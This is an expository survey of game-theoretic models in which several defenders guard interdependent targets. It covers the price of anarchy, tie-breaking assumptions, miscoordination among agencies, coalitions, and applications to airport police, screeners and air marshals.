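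On an attack graph, the same bias can lead an owner to spread money too thinly. Suppose an intruder must pass through one gate and then either of two doors to reach a target, and each unit spent on a step multiplies the intruder's chance of passing it by e⁻¹, about 0.37. An owner with four units should spend them all on the gate, which leaves the intruder a 1.8% chance of reaching the target. An owner who weights each step separately with a = 0.65 especially values the first bit of protection at any step, and so puts about 3.1 units on the gate and 0.4 on each door. The intruder's chance then rises to 2.8%.

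How much the bias matters also depends on how neighbours' precautions combine. *Interdependent Security Games on Networks* (2015) examines it in three standard cases. In a total-effort game, a site's safety depends on the average precaution taken by the site and its neighbours. In a weakest-link game it depends on the lowest, and in a best-shot game on the highest. Suppose three neighbours take precautions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the probability that an attack succeeds is one minus the relevant figure. That probability is 30% in the first game, 70% in the second and 10% in the third. In the weakest-link game, one owner who wrongly decides that a precaution isn't worth the money can leave everyone vulnerable despite the others' spending, while in the best-shot game one careful owner can make up for the rest.

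## Several defenders guarding parts of one system

An airline that screens its bags makes its partners safer, but a guard can make a neighbour less safe, because an attacker who sees the guard may strike the neighbour instead. Lou and colleagues study both effects in games where several defenders each commit to a plan and one attacker observes all the plans before choosing a target.

### Ten agencies and one attacker

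Suppose ten agencies each guard one target. If an attack succeeds, the agency guarding that target loses 1 and the others lose nothing. Guarding a target all the time costs 0.5, and guarding it half the time costs half as much. The attacker strikes once, at the target with the lowest coverage, and picks at random if several are tied.

A single planner in charge of all ten targets would protect nothing and lose 1. Guarding some of them would only move the attack to an unguarded one, and guarding all of them would cost 5.

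Separate agencies end up at the other extreme. If none of them guards anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked and expects to lose 0.1. An agency that guards its target 1% of the time pays 0.005 and is safe, because the attacker will choose one of the nine unguarded targets. The others then have the same reason to guard slightly more than that, and this continues until all ten guard all the time. Each then pays 0.5. An agency that stopped would save 0.5 but lose 1, because the attacker would be certain to strike it. Full protection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the total cost is 5.

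The price of anarchy measures this waste by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost a single planner could achieve. Here it is 5. With n agencies, a loss of v and a protection cost of c, it equals nc/v as long as c is at most v and v is less than nc. With the same v and c, a hundred agencies would therefore pay 50 times as much as a planner. If v is at least nc, the planner would guard everything too, and the price of anarchy is 1.

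When protection costs more than the loss it prevents, no equilibrium exists. Full protection isn't worth the cost, and if all the agencies protect at the same lower level, any one of them gains by guarding slightly more than the rest. This happens because the attacker moves last. If he moved at the same time as the agencies, a mixed-strategy equilibrium would always exist.

Lou and colleagues then look for the best approximate equilibrium, the one that minimizes the largest gain any agency could make by changing its plan. If protection costs 2 in the example, each agency guards its target half the time and could gain at most 0.05 by doing something else. The total cost is 10.5, while a planner would still lose only 1.

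### Several targets per agency

In the second model each agency owns k targets. Since the attacker strikes only once, an agency that drops all its guards saves kc and loses v. Full protection is therefore an equilibrium only if v is at least kc. Otherwise, in the best approximate equilibrium, every target has a coverage of v/(kc). With ten agencies, a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.5 per target, the results are:

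| Targets per agency | Coverage of each target | Exact equilibrium? | Total cost | Planner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | No | 10.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | No | 10.8 | 1 |

When no exact equilibrium exists, each agency spends 1 on guards, as much as it would lose in an attack. Adding targets then spreads the same money more thinly, so the price of anarchy never exceeds n + 1 for n agencies, or 11 here. It still grows without limit as the number of agencies rises.

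The third model allows any payoffs for a target that is left alone, attacked while guarded or attacked while unguarded. Lou and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the price of anarchy then usually stays below a fixed limit however many agencies there are. This happens because the ratio includes costs that the agencies' choices don't affect. If every target cost its owner 1 to run, whatever the attacker did, no agency would change its plan, but the total cost for ten agencies with one target each would rise from 5 to 15, and the total under a central planner from 1 to 11. The ratio would fall from 5 to 1.36, although the agencies would still waste 4 between them. In the general model, too, the waste grows in proportion to the number of agencies, even when the ratio stays below its limit.

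### Ties when there is more than one defender

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. With two defenders, the same choice can't favour both.

Suppose two agencies each own a target worth 1, place no value on the other's, and could guard their own at very little cost. If neither guards, the attacker is indifferent between the two targets. Each agency assumes that ties go its way, so it expects the attacker to strike the other target and spends nothing, but the attacker will strike one of them. Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2014) found in *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* that this assumption about ties can lead to serious under-investment when independent agencies each use a similar model.

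Lou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker chooses at random among his best targets, so every defender expects the same behavior from him. They call the result an average-case Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Computing one defender's best reply

Lou and colleagues compute equilibria numerically when targets differ in value and damage spreads between them. They start with a program that finds one defender's best plan while the others' plans stay fixed. A plan sets how often the defender uses each available level of protection at each of its targets. Failures spread by the independent cascade described earlier, and the program uses the resulting effective values, calculated separately for each defender.

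The program has to identify every target that the attacker likes best, because he may strike any of them. Let A_j be his expected payoff from target j, h the highest of these payoffs, and s_j the gap between the two, h − A_j. For each target there is also a yes-or-no variable a_j, and M is a large constant:

0 ≤ s_j ≤ (1 − a_j) × M

a_j + M × s_j ≥ 1

The first line, which the air marshal program also uses, forces the gap to be zero wherever a_j is 1. The second forces a_j to be 1 wherever the gap is zero, so a_j marks exactly the targets tied for best. The defender maximizes her average payoff over the marked targets, minus the cost of protection. This average isn't linear because the set of marked targets varies, but a standard substitution turns it into linear constraints, which leaves a mixed-integer linear program. Because computers round numbers, the program treats targets with nearly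 equal payoffs as tied.

To approximate an equilibrium, the researchers start from many sets of plans, including random ones, one where nobody guards anything and one where everybody guards everything. From each starting point, the defenders take turns switching to their best reply. The researchers keep the set of plans in which the most any defender could gain by switching is smallest. In trials with two defenders and ten targets, and with five defenders and 20 targets, this method got closer to equilibrium than random search, simulated annealing (a general-purpose search method) or best replies from a single starting point.

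### When linked owners protect too much or too little

The main tests used artificial networks of 64 targets. Some were regular grids, some had random links, and some had a few highly connected hubs. The researchers divided each network among one to 64 defenders, with as few links as possible between different defenders' targets.

When a link had a 0.1 to 0.3 probability of transmitting a failure, dividing the network among a few owners barely changed total welfare. With many owners, welfare fell sharply because they guarded too much, and it was lowest when each target had its own owner. On the grid, the drop occurred with fewer owners than on the other networks.

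With stronger links, results were worst when the network had a moderate number of owners, who guarded far too little. A network with one owner per target came close to the planner's result.

A variation on the ten-agency example helps explain why extreme division can work so well. Suppose a successful attack on one target also brings down each of the other nine with probability p, and each agency loses 1 if its target falls. An agency then loses 1 from a successful attack on its own target and an expected p from one elsewhere. As long as p is below 1, it still gains by guarding slightly more than the rest, so the race again ends in full protection.

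| Probability p | Planner's cost | Cost with ten separate agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The agencies behave the same way throughout. Once p passes 4/9, an attack does so much damage that the planner would also choose full protection. The result is good only because the agencies' selfish competition happens to end at the level of protection the planner would choose.

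Owners guard too little when most of the damage falls on somebody else. In the running example, suppose a power company owns the substation, which is worth 4 to it, and an airport owns the terminal, which is worth 10. The airport guards the terminal fully, but losing the substation still shuts the terminal half the time. If guarding the substation costs 6, the company won't pay, because it would lose only 4 without the guard. Guarding it is still worthwhile for the two owners together, because they would otherwise lose 9, which is the substation's 4 plus half of the terminal's 10.

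Lou and colleagues see a similar problem in the moderately divided networks, where the targets most in need of protection are central ones on the boundaries between owners. An owner with several targets also gains little by pushing the attacker from one to another nearby, since the damage may spread back. An owner with a single target doesn't have that worry, so protection rises again when the network is divided more finely.

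Results on three maps of real power networks were most like those on the grid. Most ways of dividing these networks among owners gave results close to the planner's, but when there were very many owners, they guarded too much, even with fairly strong links. Small chains of targets branch off the main part of these networks. The owner of the point where a chain connects provided most of the defence, because a failure has to pass through that point to reach the chain. This pattern weakened when links were strong and different owners held parts of the same chain.

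The connections on these maps are real, but the failures follow the cascade rule, which does not account for how power flows after a line is lost. The maps are therefore better evidence of how ownership boundaries affect incentives than of which substations a utility should guard.

### Paying for a neighbour's defence

In the substation example, the airport expects to lose 5 if the substation is unguarded, so it could pay the company slightly more than 2 to guard it, and both would be better off.

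Hota, Clements and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets*, found the same incentive in a model of two utilities whose control systems share a corporate network and an equipment supplier. Each utility spends a fixed budget on making particular attack steps harder, and spending x on a step multiplies an intruder's chance of success there by e⁻ˣ. The researchers kept the combined budget at 20 and varied the split. When the utilities faced similar risks but had very unequal budgets, total losses could be much higher than under a single planner. Letting each utility also defend steps inside the other's system reduced the total loss.

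In this model, each utility adds up the risks to its assets, assuming the intruder takes the best route to each one. One utility's defences therefore never divert him to the other, so the two do not race to over-protect. Whether defenders spend too much or too little depends heavily on whether the modeller assumes the attacker will switch targets.

### Agencies that guard the same places

In ports and airports, several agencies may guard the same target. Even agencies with the same goal lose some effectiveness by scheduling separately. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues call this loss the price of miscoordination.

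In their basic example, two agencies each have one team to guard three equally valuable targets, which we can think of as terminals. The first agency's team can guard terminal 1 or 2, and the second's can guard terminal 2 or 3. The table compares these teams' results with those of two teams that each choose among all three terminals at random.

| How the agencies plan | Coverage of each terminal |
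|---|---|
| Each picks any of the three at random | 0.56 |
| Each keeps to its own pair, with the best odds but separate draws | 0.62 |
| One shared draw decides both posts | 0.67 |

Dividing the terminals recovers about half of the loss without daily contact between the agencies. The remaining loss comes from days when both teams go to terminal 2.

The loss from not coordinating can be much larger if the middle terminal is so sensitive that it must always have a guard. A shared coin toss can send the teams to terminals 1 and 2 or to terminals 2 and 3, which always covers the middle one and covers the other two half the time. With separate tosses, the middle terminal would be empty a quarter of the time, so one agency has to keep its team there permanently, and the terminal that only that team could have covered never gets a guard. Jiang and colleagues proved that the loss in such cases can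 be arbitrarily large. When all targets are identical, coordinated coverage is at most about 1.58 times uncoordinated coverage.

Agencies that plan as if they were alone can do worse still. Suppose there are ten identical targets in two groups of five, and each agency's team can guard either its whole group at once or any single target in the other group. If each team guards its own group, every target is always covered. But an agency that expects no help will spread its team evenly over its six options, covering each target one-sixth of the time. Even if the second agency then responds as well as it can, some target will be covered at most a third of the time. In simulations of realistic port patrols, the losses from poor coordination were smaller than in these worst cases but still significant.

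### When the agencies want different things

Agencies may also value the same targets differently. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) models agencies that each have their own payoffs and a fixed number of guards, who can go to any target. Using the guards costs nothing extra, so the agencies can't overspend, but they compete to influence which target is attacked.

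Each agency assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will choose the one that agency least wants attacked. An exact equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. But for any positive margin, there is a set of plans from which no agency can gain more than that margin by changing its own plan. As the margin shrinks, these plans approach a limit, which an efficient method can approximate. These limiting plans spread the guards so that the attacker is indifferent among all the targets that get any protection.

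Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, object that each agency then expects an attack on a different target, though only one attack will come. A tiny error in the attacker's estimated payoffs would also break the tie between targets and could change the agencies' results drastically. They replace the attacker who always makes the exact best reply with one whose choice changes smoothly with his payoffs, as in quantal response. Approximate equilibria then always exist and remain approximate equilibria when the payoff estimates are slightly wrong.

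Patrol routes can also keep defenders' plans from settling. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) considers local and federal police whose patrols pass through several neighbourhoods in turn. In its example, four sites form a square, and one agency divides its effort between the rows while the other divides its effort between the columns. The agencies would rather see attacks on opposite diagonals. Whichever site the attacker chooses, one agency can shift its patrols and send him to a site it minds less.

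An equilibrium always exists for two agencies if a patrol may leave part of its assignment unprotected, such as one stop. In that case, Song and colleagues can compute an equilibrium in polynomial time, and they extend the method to more agencies under a further condition. Their model assumes that every attack succeeds, so guards can only divert the attacker to another target, which is a severe simplification for police who might catch him.

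### Joint plans and coalitions

The agencies could avoid this conflict by pooling their guards and letting one authority place them. If two agencies each patrol a target half the time, independently of each other, at least one is there 75% of the time. A joint schedule could cover the target all the time with the same effort.

In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) ask whether an authority coordinating several agencies could waste nothing, leave every agency at least as well off as in the worst equilibrium without coordination, and give none of them a reason to lie about which targets it values. They prove that no set of rules can always do all three. With three or more targets, the last two demands already conflict, because the only rules that give no agency a reason to lie always pick one particular agency's favourite plan, which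 can leave another agency worse off than it would be without coordination. If the authority already knows what each agency values, it can satisfy the other two demands, but it may be unable to make the agencies follow the plan, because some could gain by moving their own guards.

Payments may help coordinate agencies where rules alone fail. In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021), a coordinator offers to reimburse particular agencies for losses at particular targets. This encourages the agencies to concentrate on different places and reduces overlapping patrols.

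Mutzari, Gan and Kraus reach a more hopeful result in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* by asking whether a coalition, once formed, would hold together. They prove that a coalition of all the defenders always has a joint plan that no group would gain by leaving, and that an efficient method can find it. The result assumes that if some defenders leave, the rest take revenge by placing their guards so that at least one of the leavers doesn't gain. A police force is unlikely to leave a terminal exposed just to punish a federal agency, so real coalitions may be less stable. In a later paper by Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, a stable coalition still exists under this assumption when the attacker's choices are uncertain, but under a stricter definition of stability there may be none.

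### Police, screeners and air marshals

Jiang and colleagues note that city, state and federal agencies at Los Angeles airport each control their own guards and schedules. None of the researchers cited in this section tested a plan for several agencies at a working airport, so the models can suggest only where losses are likely.

The race to over-protect arises only when each agency chooses how much to spend and suffers only if the attacker picks its own target. These conditions fit rival airports that pay for their own police better than they fit agencies inside one airport. An attack in one terminal can disrupt the whole airport, as the 2013 shooting did, so the airport police would gain little by pushing an attacker from a car park towards a screening hall. Their budgets are also largely fixed when they draw up a roster.

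Poor coordination is the more likely problem inside an airport, and the agencies can fix part of it without agreeing on payoffs. The police could tell the TSA which terminals the dogs will visit that day, and the TSA could send mobile teams to the others. The three-terminal example suggests that even a fixed division of terminals would help. Agencies with different priorities might still object, since better coverage in one terminal can make another the attacker's best target.

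The screeners and the air marshals both work for the TSA, which could plan them together. This would be useful because screening affects where marshals are most needed, just as the checkpoints at Los Angeles affect where dog teams are most needed. Suppose one marshal must choose between two flights from different airports, a successful attack on either would cause a loss of 10, and better screening at the first airport stops 30% of attackers. The marshal should then take the first flight only about 41% of the time. A scheduler who doesn't know about the better screening would split the marshal's time evenly, which raises the expected loss from an attack on the second flight from 4.12 to 5.
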